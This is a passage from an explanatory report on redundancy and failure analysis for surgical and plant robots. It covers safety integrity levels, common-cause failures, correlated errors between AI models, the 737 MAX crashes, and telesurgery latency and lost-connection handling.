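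A surgical robot could do the same. Its monitor is most likely to intervene when the instrument is close to a vessel, the view is poor or the tissue has moved unexpectedly, and a surgeon who takes over then has to deal with the same conditions. *The robotic PIANO* (Marano, Barone and colleagues, 2026), a review of how surgeons control several functions from one console, argues that a technically capable function is still unsafe if it is unclear who may override it or recover from its failure. The review offers no timing data, but the Tempe and Air France crashes both support making the transfer explicit.

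A stop should leave the surgeon time to take over. A simple controller brings the instrument to rest and keeps it in a state suited to the task, with the jaws closed if they are holding a vessel. The console shows which limit triggered the stop. The arm stays where it is until the surgeon has matched her hand controls to it and confirmed that she has control. If the state cannot last until then, the bedside team needs an instrument ready before the robot starts.

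## Redundancy and how much risk it removes

A robot's brake can stick, and a surgeon can reach the stop button too late. How much a second protection reduces the risk depends on how often each one fails and whether both fail together. Engineers at chemical plants and on oil platforms have been estimating this for decades, and a hospital or utility can use their methods to decide how many protections a robot function needs.

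### Safety integrity levels

The standard IEC 61508 divides safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The level depends on the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a protective function fails when a dangerous situation arises. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a guide from an industry group, lists the bands:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
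|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A level applies to a complete function, which consists of the sensor that detects the danger, the logic that selects a response, and the brake or valve that carries it out. An unreliable brake makes the stop unreliable even if the sensor is excellent.

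These bands are for functions that have to act about once a year or less. A surgical arm checks its position continuously, and for such functions the standard's bands are based on dangerous failures per hour instead. SIL 3 means one dangerous failure every 10 million to 100 million hours. If each of the 11,710 da Vinci systems installed as of June 2026 ran for 1,000 hours a year and depended on one function with the highest failure rate SIL 3 allows, the whole fleet would have about one dangerous failure a year.

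The probabilities cover only random hardware failures, not software mistakes, which can cause a failure every time the same conditions occur. IEC 61508 requires more rigorous design and checking at higher safety integrity levels to prevent such mistakes, but the benefit is hard to express as a probability.

Under the general medical standard, IEC 60601-1, a surgical robot must remain safe after any single fault, and its makers do not have to use SILs. The single-fault requirement is a useful minimum, but it does not address how likely two faults are, especially if the first can stay hidden for months.

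### From tolerable risk to a required level

Teams often find the required level with layer of protection analysis, which BSI's *BS IEC 61511-3:2003* (2003) describes for the process industries. They estimate how often a hazardous event would begin, multiply that frequency by the probability that each protection fails, and compare the result with the frequency the company will tolerate. IEC (2026) now sells a 2016 edition of this part.

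Suppose the robot at the pumping station would open the wrong valve once in ten years, and water would then take 40 minutes to fill an underground chamber where technicians may be working. The company is willing to tolerate a flooded chamber once in 100,000 years. It therefore needs to reduce the risk by a factor of

0.1 ÷ 0.00001 = 10,000

| Protection | Risk reduction | Floods per year that remain |
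|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.1 |
| An interlock stops the pump when a float switch rises | 100 | 0.001 |
| The plant operator responds to an alarm | 10 | 0.0001 |
| Still missing | 10 | 0.00001 |

The company could get the remaining tenfold reduction in risk by adding an overflow drain, which needs no power or instruments. It could also improve the interlock so that it fails once in 1,000 demands instead of once in 100. A second alarm for the same operator would reduce the risk very little.

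The risk reductions can be multiplied only if the protections are independent. If the alarm takes its signal from the interlock's float switch, a stuck float disables both. The company can then count only the interlock, and the risk reduction still needed rises from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100.

BSI's worked example, a chemical reactor in which high pressure could rupture a column and start a fire, follows the same principle. If the cooling water fails, the team counts the reactor's steam control loop as reducing the risk tenfold. If that loop is what fails, the team cannot count it, and the estimated frequency rises from once in 10 million years to once in a million years.

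The company also has to add up the risks from all its hazards. Ten hazards that each just meet the limit would together cause a serious accident once in 10,000 years. The calculation can't determine the limit, which is a judgement about how much risk people should accept.

### How much credit a person gets

The tenfold risk reduction credited to the plant operator comes from BSI's list of typical values, which gives a probability of 0.1 that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm. An engineer who wants to claim a larger reduction must design the whole chain, from the sensor to the operator's controls, as a safety system under the standard.

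The same list gives 0.01 to 0.0001 for a trained person who is not under stress, and 0.5 to 1.0 for a person under stress. A surgeon who suddenly has to stop severe bleeding is closer to the second case. If that range applied to her, her response would at best halve the risk.

*Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* reports that some practitioners give an alarm response no credit for reducing risk, while others claim it reduces risk more than tenfold.

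Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, accept a failure probability of 0.1 on expert judgement alone only under four conditions:

- The operator has at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act.
- The operator has explicit criteria and instructions for responding.
- The response does not involve several people.
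- The operator can see whether the action is working.

If any condition isn't met, the company has to calculate the probability or collect data, for example from drills. Bridges and colleagues usually also want the operator to finish within half the time available. The plant operator has 40 minutes, so she could qualify if she can close another valve herself and watch the water level fall.

The operator would lose the credit if she had approved the wrong valve herself. Bridges and colleagues do not count on operators to correct events that their own errors started, because the tiredness or misunderstanding behind the error may persist.

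The time condition requires 15 minutes, which is 1,500 times the 0.6 seconds a surgeon may have to stop an instrument. Emergency undocking involves several people, so it also needs more than expert judgement. These conditions come from consultants' experience with industrial plants, where operators often wait for an alarm, whereas a surgeon is already watching the tissue. A hospital might still justify some risk-reduction credit for the surgeon, but it would need measured response times.

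### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliner crashes show what can happen when designers overestimate what people can do. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

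On both flights, the sensor feeding MCAS gave a false reading, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing was relying on the pilots as the second protection. It had assumed they would recognise and correct an unwanted movement within about four seconds.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without reproducing the sensor failure. In the real flights, the false reading also made the control column vibrate and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to diagnose the problem while several alarms were going off at once.

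Pilots could sometimes recover. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the electric motor that moves the tail surface, and landed safely. After the crash, Boeing told pilots to respond the same way. The Ethiopian crew did, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface by hand, and they later switched the motor back on.

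Bridges and colleagues ask whether an operator is strong enough to perform the required action, such as closing a manual valve. A hospital should likewise ask whether staff are strong enough to release a robot's jaws by hand in an emergency, because clear instructions are not enough if staff cannot carry them out.

Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to stop pushing the nose down if their readings differ too much. The aircraft can fly without MCAS, so the software does not need to identify which sensor is right.

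### Voting between channels

Engineers describe redundant protections by how many channels must detect a danger before the robot stops. A channel is a complete set of components that can detect the danger and signal for a stop.

| Arrangement | The robot stops if | A missed stop takes | A false stop takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | The channel detects danger | One failure | One false signal |
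| One-out-of-two | Either channel detects danger | Two failures | One false signal |
| Two-out-of-three | Any two channels detect danger | Two failures | Two false signals |

One-out-of-two is better at preventing missed stops, but it roughly doubles the number of false stops. Two-out-of-three protects against both, but it needs a third channel and a reliable way to count the votes.

To calculate the probability of a missed stop, let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test, T the time between tests, and β (beta) the share of failures that disable all the channels at once. These shared failures are common-cause failures. If tests reveal every fault and repairs take little time, the longer formulas in the 61508 Association's guide reduce to:

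One channel: λT ÷ 2

One-out-of-two: ((1 − β)λT)² ÷ 3 + βλT ÷ 2

Two-out-of-three: ((1 − β)λT)² + βλT ÷ 2

A failure can occur at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval, which gives the formula for one channel. The chance that two channels have both failed independently grows with the square of the time since the last test, and its average over the interval is a third of its final value. Three channels form three pairs, so the corresponding term is three times as large. The term with β alone treats all the channels as one.

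Suppose the hidden failure rate is 0.000002 per hour, or about one failure in 57 years, tests are yearly (8,760 hours apart), and beta is 5%.

| Arrangement | From independent failures | From common causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | | | 0.0088 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.00009 | 0.00044 | 0.00053 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.00028 | 0.00044 | 0.00072 |

The single channel falls in the SIL 2 band, and the one-out-of-two and two-out-of-three arrangements fall in the SIL 3 band. Adding a second channel makes a missed stop about 17 times less likely, compared with about 86 times if the channels failed independently. Although only one failure in 20 is shared, common causes account for 83% of the remaining probability of a missed stop in the one-out-of-two arrangement and 61% in the two-out-of-three arrangement.

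### When false stops cause harm

These formulas leave out false stops, which can injure a patient if the arm is holding a bleeding vessel. Suppose a surgical arm needs its protective stop once in ten years, and failing to stop would always injure somebody. Suppose also that each channel gives a false signal once in ten years, 5% of false signals affect all the channels, and one false stop in 100 causes an injury.

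| Arrangement | Injuries per year from missed stops | Injuries per year from false stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.00088 | 0.00100 | 0.00188 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.00005 | 0.00195 | 0.00200 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.00007 | 0.00005 | 0.00012 |

With these invented but plausible figures, the second channel prevents nearly all missed stops but makes the patient slightly less safe overall. The third channel cuts the total risk by more than 90%, provided staff replace a faulty channel before another gives a false signal.

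Stopping a burr rarely injures anyone, so one-out-of-two is a sensible arrangement for its power. The case for two-out-of-three is stronger for an arm that holds vessels shut.

### How large is the common-cause share?

The results depend heavily on beta, which engineers often estimate by judgement. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) tried to measure it by reviewing about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They discussed the failures with operating staff to identify those with a shared cause.

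The recommended betas ranged from 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an industry handbook from 2013. For instruments that measure pressure, temperature, level or flow, the recommended value rose from 6% to 15%. The installations differed widely, and some had no common-cause failures for certain equipment, so an average may be far from the right value for a particular site.

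If beta is 15% instead of 5%, the failure probability of the one-out-of-two arrangement in the example rises from 0.00053 to about 0.0014, which moves the same equipment into the SIL 2 band. This report has no comparable field data for surgical robots, so a manufacturer that assumes 5% should explain why its sensors share fewer weaknesses than those on an oil platform.

Engineers also disagree about how to apply beta to three channels. An event that disables any two of them defeats a two-out-of-three arrangement, even if the third still works. The 61508 Association therefore multiplies beta by 1.5, following IEC 61508. *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* (Lundteigen and Rausand) presents a Norwegian method that doubles it, as does *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025). In the example, the failure probability becomes about 0.0009 with the IEC factor, which is in the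 SIL 3 band, and about 0.0012 with the Norwegian factor, which is in the SIL 2 band.

The next edition of IEC 61508's hardware part will add requirements on common-cause failures. Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3* lists 13 November 2026 as the date voting closes. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition of the whole standard.

### The weakest part and the yearly test

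The 61508 Association works through an example function with three pressure sensors, a duplicated processor and two shut-off valves. It first estimates that the function reduces risk 777-fold. When it multiplies beta by 1.5 for the three-channel parts, the estimate falls to 717. It falls much further, to 295, when the calculation allows for tests that miss some faults.

The valves account for about 80% of the failure probability, so adding a fourth pressure sensor would barely reduce it. The association assumes that the yearly valve test reveals only 85% of hidden faults, because technicians time the valve's closing but do not check for internal leaks. A hospital could similarly miss faults in a surgical robot's brake by checking that it clicks but not that it can hold the arm's weight.

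Testing more often can sometimes replace an extra channel. If technicians tested the single channel in the example monthly instead of yearly, its failure probability would fall to about 0.0007, roughly the same as that of three channels tested yearly. A surgical robot can test many of its parts each time staff switch it on. Tests help only with faults they can detect, and a self-test that runs on faulty software may miss the fault it was designed to find.

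### Redundancy in a surgical arm

A robotic arm calculates the position of its instrument from its joint angles. An error of one degree at a joint 400 millimetres from the tip moves the tip by about 7 millimetres, enough to reach a neighbouring vessel. Engineers can therefore fit two position sensors to each joint and stop the arm if the readings differ. Two sensors can reveal a fault but not which reading is wrong, so an arm that has to keep working needs a third source of information.

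The sensors' location matters as much as their number. If two sensors both measure the motor's rotation and the cable between the motor and the joint snaps, both will report a movement that the joint never made. Putting one sensor on the motor and one on the joint would reveal the break. It would not reveal a registration error, because both sensors would still report the arm's position correctly.

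Many robot brakes grip the joint with a spring and release it with electric current, so the joint locks if the power fails. Two brakes can hold an arm even if one has worn out. But if one switch supplies current to both and sticks on, neither brake will close. Two switches in series solve this problem, since either can cut the current. However, the second switch could also fail and cut the current by mistake, closing the brakes when they should stay open.

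If wall power fails, a backup battery can keep a surgical robot's jaws closed and let staff remove the instruments. It does not protect against a fault in the circuit that carries power from both the wall and the battery to the arm. Staff should test the battery under the arm's full load, since an old battery can show a normal voltage until the motors draw current.

The surgeon is also part of the redundancy, and she can share a weakness with the machine. If smoke hides a vessel from the camera, she cannot see it on the screen, and software that uses the same picture may miss it too. Because these failures are not independent, the hospital cannot multiply their probabilities to estimate how often both the surgeon and the software will miss a vessel.

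### Redundancy in a plant robot

The most important check for the valve robot is that it has reached the right valve. Comparing two cameras on the same mast can reveal a dirty lens, but both cameras will be wrong if the robot has mistaken its position on the map and the valves look alike. A radio tag on each valve provides a separate way to identify it, if a technician has attached the right tag.

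The robot's grip needs a different protection. A limiter can keep the gripper from closing the valve too quickly, and a pressure relief valve on the pipe can protect the main if the limiter fails. The relief valve does not use the robot's power, software or sensors, so it shares few causes of failure with the limiter. The relief valve could still fail if the freezing weather that damaged the gripper also blocked the valve's outlet.

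Backup power is less important for this robot than for the surgical arm, because the valve usually stays where it is if the battery dies halfway through a turn. The plant operator still needs another way to move the valve, and a dead robot must not block access to the handwheel.

### Independently written programs

Redundancy is harder to achieve in software than in brakes because two copies of the same program contain the same mistakes. In the 1970s, engineers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the computer accepts the majority answer. This should make the system much more reliable if the programs fail independently.

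John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

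Knight and Leveson then ran one million random tests on each of the 27 programs and checked the results against an extensively tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several programs failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed together.

Jack Ganssle, a writer on embedded systems, quotes Knight and Leveson's conclusion that the data rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level. The students had not copied from one another. Knight and Leveson had suspected beforehand that some parts of a problem are harder, so people who work separately still make the same mistakes there. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar.

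Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. A fair objection is that an experiment with students and one small problem cannot provide a beta for commercial software. The experiment does show that using separate teams is not enough to justify assuming that program versions fail independently.

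According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Les Hatton later argued that using different software versions can improve reliability even when their failures are correlated. The size of the benefit depends on how often the versions fail together, which a manufacturer has to measure.

Engineers can also detect errors by comparing the outputs of two programs, without taking a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed, and an Airbus A310 control system that disconnected itself in the same situation. This approach suits a robot that can stop safely, but it misses an error if both programs give the same wrong answer.

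### Do different AI models make the same errors?

A hospital might use two AI models to identify the bile duct and let the robot cut only if their results match. Even if the models come from different companies, they may have been trained on similar images.

Most of the evidence concerns language models answering multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same answer when both were wrong. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, pairs picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The models agreed substantially more often. Two related models from Meta agreed in 97% of the cases where both were wrong.

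Models from the same developer or with the same basic design tended to agree more on errors. So did more accurate models, even when they had less in common. A hospital that replaced both its models with more accurate ones would probably see fewer errors, but the remaining errors might overlap more.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. Comparing the vote with the best single model slightly favours the model, because a user may not know in advance which model is best.

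The 87% figure describes what happens after models have failed and leaves out how often they fail together, so it is not a beta. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes both. The measure is the number of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one is wrong. Suppose two models each make ten errors on 100 questions. They give the same wrong answer on six questions and are never both wrong on the rest. At least one model is wrong on 14 questions, so the measure is 6 ÷ 14, or 43%.

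A manufacturer could make the same calculation with images from real operations. Results on legal questions are weak evidence of how often two vision models would confuse the same pair of ducts, and differences in the models' design are a poor substitute for a test. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) makes a similar point about AI-written programs, which can differ in wording and structure without failing independently. Until a manufacturer has measured the overlap, pairing a vision model with a force sensor or the surgeon's inspection is easier to justify than pairing it with another vision model.

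### Can extra protection reduce safety?

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding protections can make a dangerous system less safe, and he described three ways this could happen. He was writing about proposals to put more guards at nuclear sites.

An added safeguard can cause a failure that defeats the others. If each guard has a one in 1,000 chance of being a saboteur, increasing the number of guards from 50 to 100 raises the chance of having at least one saboteur from about 5% to 10%. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that designers had added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

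People may also do less because they expect others to act, as the two operators at the valve might. Sagan called this social shirking.

His third concern was overcompensation, in which an organisation uses its new protection as a reason to take more risk. For example, a hospital that adds a second brake to a robot might let it move twice as fast near an artery, making the operation quicker but possibly no safer.

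Sagan's argument is mainly a warning, because his examples do not show how often added protection causes more harm than it prevents. The surgical arm calculation supports him in one case, where a second channel increased total injuries, but it also shows that a different arrangement can avoid the problem.

One of engineers' replies to his concern about shared failures is diversity, which means using backups of a different design. If a programmable safety system reduces a risk 3,300-fold, adding a second copy will not reduce it 11 million-fold, because both copies run the same software. A simple relay with its own switch might reduce the risk only 130-fold alone, but it would still work if the software failed. Together, the programmable system and the relay would in theory reduce the risk about 430,000-fold. The real figure would be lower, since lightning or poor maintenance could disable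 both.

Physically separating backup equipment makes it less likely that one flood, fire or impact will destroy all of it. At Fukushima Daiichi, the tsunami disabled most of the emergency generators, but one at Unit 6 survived. It stood in a separate building on higher ground and was air-cooled, so it did not need the seawater pumps that the waves had destroyed. Operators used it to power Units 5 and 6, and neither reactor's fuel melted.

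Separation and diversity do not help if one technician sets both sensors with the same faulty instrument. Hauge and colleagues include operation and maintenance among the main sources of common-cause failure, along with design and the environment. A hospital can have different technicians test the two sensors on different days with different reference instruments. A mistake in the first test then affects only one sensor, and the second technician may notice that the two disagree.

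Preventing social shirking and overcompensation requires changes in how people work. Making one person responsible for each fault reduces shirking. To prevent overcompensation, a hospital that adds a brake to a robot should not raise its speed limit unless a new calculation shows that the patient would remain at least as safe at the higher speed.

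## Remote surgery: delay, lost connections and the local backup team

In remote surgery, also called telesurgery, the surgeon's console is in a different building from the patient, sometimes on another continent. The surgeon still directs and supervises every movement, but over a network that can slow down or fail. Hospitals therefore add redundancy with a second network path and a second surgeon close to the patient.

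### From the surgeon's hand to the screen

Each movement sets off a chain of events:

1. Sensors in the hand controls measure the movement.
2. The console sends the new position across the network.
3. The robot's motors move the instrument.
4. A camera films the instrument, and an encoder compresses the picture.
5. The picture crosses the network, and a decoder restores it for the surgeon's screen.

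*Expert Consensus‐Based Technical Guidelines for Remote Robotic‐Assisted Surgery and Procedures* (Wang, Buehler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two delays. Network latency is the time a signal takes to cross the network and come back. Teleoperation latency is the time from when the surgeon moves the controls until she sees the instrument move. Teleoperation latency is always longer, but hospitals often report only network latency.

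Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, report a video processing delay of about 50 milliseconds and a mechanical delay for their robot of usually less than 100 milliseconds. The table adds these figures to network delays from real operations. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, measured the network delays on the two routes within China, and *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* gives the average network delay from Shanghai to Kuwait.

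| Delay in milliseconds | Hefei–Beijing, 1,000 km | Urumqi–Beijing, 2,800 km | Shanghai–Kuwait, 7,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, there and back | 20 | 48 | 164 |
| Video processing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Delay added by distance | 70 | 98 | 214 |
| Robot's mechanics, up to | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total, up to | 170 | 198 | 314 |

Other robots will have different video and mechanical delays, and the last column assumes that the 164 milliseconds cover only the network.

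Faster computers can shorten video processing, but they can't reduce the time signals take to travel. The signals between Shanghai and Kuwait covered 28,000 kilometres there and back, twice the direct round-trip distance. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so travel took about 140 of the 164 milliseconds, and a more direct cable would shorten the delay more than a better video encoder would.

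### What delay does to performance

A surgeon who sees her instrument move after a delay tends to overshoot the target and then correct, though she still moves straight to it if the delay is short. With a longer delay, the instrument swings back and forth around the target, according to research cited in *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model*.

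Delay also leaves the surgeon less time to judge a movement. In the earlier example of an instrument approaching a blood vessel, an added delay of 100 milliseconds would cut that time from 0.3 to 0.2 seconds.

Nankaku and colleagues tested 34 people, from medical students to experienced robotic surgeons, on a platform that moved from side to side 12 times a minute, about as often as a patient breathes. The hardest task, passing rings from one instrument to the other and placing them on rods, took 40.7 seconds without added delay, 51.2 seconds with 100 milliseconds of delay and 58.7 seconds with 150. Mistakes rose steeply only between 200 and 300 milliseconds, perhaps because people slowed down to avoid them at shorter delays.

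The platform's movement helps explain why delay mattered so much. If it moved one centimetre to either side of its centre, its top speed was about 12.6 millimetres per second. At that speed, the target could be 1.3 millimetres from where the surgeon saw it with a delay of 100 milliseconds, and 3.8 millimetres away with a delay of 300 milliseconds.

Nankaku and colleagues concluded that delays of up to 100 milliseconds may be acceptable. Earlier experiments on stationary targets had suggested limits from 200 to 500 milliseconds. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* describes one in which 16 medical students used a surgical simulator with delays of up to one second and rated their own performance. The experimenters concluded that delays under 200 milliseconds were ideal, 400 to 500 might be acceptable, and 800 or more made surgery very difficult.

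The limits differ partly because they cover different delays. The 100-millisecond limit leaves out the robot's mechanical delay, so the total could be close to 200 milliseconds, the simulator study's ideal limit. The rest of the difference comes from the studies' use of different tasks and standards. A student may feel in control of a needle in still tissue at a delay that would make her miss a moving vessel.

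The 100-millisecond limit is not a safety threshold either. It rests largely on the finding that just five experienced surgeons with that delay performed about as well as less experienced people without it. All participants faced the delays in increasing order, so practice may have hidden some of the effect. Each test also used a constant delay, whereas delay on a real network can vary from moment to moment, which makes it harder for a surgeon to adapt.

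### The 2001 operation and the first randomised trial

In September 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a 68-year-old woman in Strasbourg, using a robot called ZEUS and a dedicated fibre-optic connection. The signals travelled more than 14,000 kilometres there and back, and the delay averaged 155 milliseconds. Based on results from this patient and six pigs, the team suggested that a delay of up to 330 milliseconds would be acceptable.

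From 2003, surgeons in Hamilton, Ontario, carried out 22 remote operations at a community hospital 400 kilometres away. Wang, Buehler and colleagues write that such projects ended in the mid-2000s because networks were slow and expensive, society was not ready, and development of suitable robots had stopped.

Interest returned with faster networks and new robots, many of them Chinese. In January 2025, the systematic review *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology* still found no randomised trials. Wang, Xia and colleagues published the first such trial a year later. They randomly assigned 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals to remote or local robotic surgery for prostate cancer or a kidney tumour.

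| | Remote | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 36 | 36 |
| Patients who had the operation | 32 | 31 |
| Conversions to another method | 0 | 0 |
| Operations postponed by an equipment failure | 0 | 1 |
| Serious complications | 1 | 0 |
| Median operating time | 151.5 minutes | 135 minutes |

The complication was a heart attack that the researchers did not consider directly related to the surgery. The difference in operating time could easily be due to chance.

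The trial is good evidence that expert surgeons can do these two operations over a well-prepared network. Every surgeon in the trial had completed more than 500 robotic operations. It is much weaker evidence about rare failures, since no conversions in 32 operations is still compatible with a true conversion rate of about 9%. The researchers had decided in advance to count remote surgery as no worse than local surgery if its success rate was less than 10 percentage points lower, which is a generous margin for an operation that surgeons can already do safely in person. The surgical teams judged success themselves, using set criteria, and the robot's manufacturer is among the authors' listed affiliations.

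*Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery* (Fong, Raptis and colleagues, 2026) reports that surgeons have performed more than 500 remote operations on people worldwide. Most of the studies it lists have fewer than 20 patients and no comparison group. Its table also counts all 72 patients in the Chinese trial as remote cases, although half were assigned to local surgery.

The first long-distance operation from the United Kingdom took place on 4 March 2026. Prokar Dasgupta, a urologist at The London Clinic, removed the prostate of a patient 2,400 kilometres away in Gibraltar (The London Clinic, 2026). King's College London (2026) gives the delay as 60 milliseconds, while IET's *Robot assisted prostate surgery carried out remotely between London and Gibraltar* gives about 48 milliseconds. Neither source defines the delay, but both figures look more like network latency than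 the full time between the surgeon's hand movement and its appearance on screen. The main connection was optical fibre, with a 5G mobile link as backup, and a medical team stood by in Gibraltar. Government of Gibraltar's *Historic live Gibraltar telesurgery showcased at Europe's leading urology congress* (2026) describes a later operation by the same partners, shown live to urologists.

### Guidelines and national rules

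Japan has allowed remote surgical support since 2019. *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition* (Mori, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) defines this as surgery in which a remote surgeon controls the robot for part of the operation while a local surgeon keeps primary responsibility. Japan does not permit full telesurgery, in which no surgeon at the patient's hospital is able to do the operation. China's medical-device regulator has approved a system for remote surgery, according to Fong and colleagues.

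Most of the detailed requirements come from professional guidelines, which are not binding in themselves. The table compares guidelines from the Japan Surgical Society, an international conference held by the Clinical Robotic Surgery Association, and a group mainly from industry.

| Requirement | Mori and colleagues (Japan) | Fong and colleagues (international) | Wang, Buehler and colleagues (industry) |
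|---|---|---|---|
| Local surgeon | Able to complete the operation | In the room for critical parts of high-risk operations, otherwise on site | Outside their scope |
| Delay | At most 100 ms added by network and processing | Total under 300 ms, ideally under 200 | No number |
| Second network path | Desirable | Required, with automatic switching | One of several accepted ways to prevent interruptions |
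| Encryption | Required unless the network is closed | Required from end to end | Required from end to end |
| Lost connection | Emergency manual with criteria for stopping | Joint plan and regular simulation training | Fail-safe design, and the robot should end the session |
| Patient consent | Required | Required, including network risks and the plan for conversion | Outside their scope |

The two delay limits are closer than they look, because the Japanese figure excludes the robot's own delay. By the earlier estimates, the delay from Urumqi to Beijing would be just within both limits, while the delay from Shanghai to Kuwait could exceed both. Surgeons still completed five operations between Shanghai and Kuwait without reported complications. The limits are therefore cautious planning values, and exceeding them doesn't necessarily cause harm.

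Fong and colleagues also ask for a network that works 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. This could be one five-minute outage or 300 one-second interruptions. A surgeon might wait out a one-second interruption with the instruments still, but if a five-minute outage happened during bleeding, someone else would have to act. So a hospital should also set a limit on how long a single interruption may last.

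Encryption prevents outsiders from reading the signals, and authentication prevents them from sending false commands. Wang, Buehler and colleagues advise robot makers to assume that the network is hostile. They suggest that the two teams exchange a code by voice before the console can connect, so that it cannot control the wrong robot. None of these measures stops an attacker from blocking the connection, so the hospital needs the same fallback for an attack as for a broken cable.

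Under the Japanese guidelines, when seeking consent, the hospital must tell patients that the local team can safely continue if the connection fails. The hospital should test the team's ability to do this before making that promise. In Brazil, Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system*, used a separate consent form that described the procedure as experimental, listed the network failures that could end it, and gave patients the right to choose conventional surgery.

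The panel behind the international recommendations strongly recommended requiring a local surgeon, but rated the supporting evidence as low in quality. The conference required 80% agreement to accept a recommendation, but only 76% of the expert panel agreed that all team members should share liability. A separate jury of ten people without expertise in remote surgery approved that recommendation unanimously. Several people who wrote the international and industry guidelines work for companies that make surgical robots or sell remote-surgery services.

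### When the connection fails

If a remote surgery system has two network lines and one fails, equipment can switch to the other before the surgeon notices. *Construction of redundant communications to enhance safety against communication interruptions* reports a test in which researchers repeatedly shut down and restored one of two commercial lines while experienced surgeons operated on pigs. The connection switched lines 175 times in 16 operations. The surgeons noticed 15 abnormalities, but none coincided with a switch. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only planned shutdowns of one line at a time, and two lines in the same trench could fail together.

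If both paths fail, the robot has to detect it. The console in Nankaku and colleagues' experiment sent 1,000 commands a second, so a robot could detect a gap within a few milliseconds. But messages often arrive slightly late, and a robot that stopped at every gap would keep interrupting the operation, so engineers set a waiting time. If it were 100 milliseconds and the arm continued at 5 millimetres per second, the instrument would travel half a millimetre before the robot reacted. An arm that holds its last commanded position would avoid this. The robot should also discard old commands arriving after the gap, or it may make movements that no longer suit the situation.

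The surgeon may notice a lost connection after the robot has detected it, because a frozen picture of still tissue looks normal. *Telemedicine and 5G Technologies* notes that the usual tool for measuring network delay is hard for non-specialists to use and that clinical teams need a simple display with a warning. Fong and colleagues want the system to alert both sites.

Next, the arm has to enter a safe state. For a short interruption, this usually means switching off the cutting current and making a category 2 stop, which leaves the motors powered. Wang, Buehler and colleagues recommend that the robot end the session when the connection is lost, but they don't specify what the arm should do with the tissue it is holding. The manufacturer and hospital have to decide that for each task.

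The two teams also need to keep talking. The Japanese guidelines require the video and voice link between the rooms to use a separate line from the robot, with a backup, such as a mobile phone, for emergencies. If the robot's line fails, the remote surgeon can still tell her colleague which vessel she was about to clip.

The local surgeon then takes over. In the Chinese trial, the patient's operating room had a second console for this. The surgeon has to transfer control to that console and match its hand controls to the instruments before moving anything. If the robot itself no longer responds, the team has to finish the operation without it.

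Nobody has published a good measurement of how long the switch to the local team takes. Wang, Xia and colleagues write that it "can be rapid", and *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China*, a report on 18 patients, describes it as immediate, but neither gives a time in seconds.

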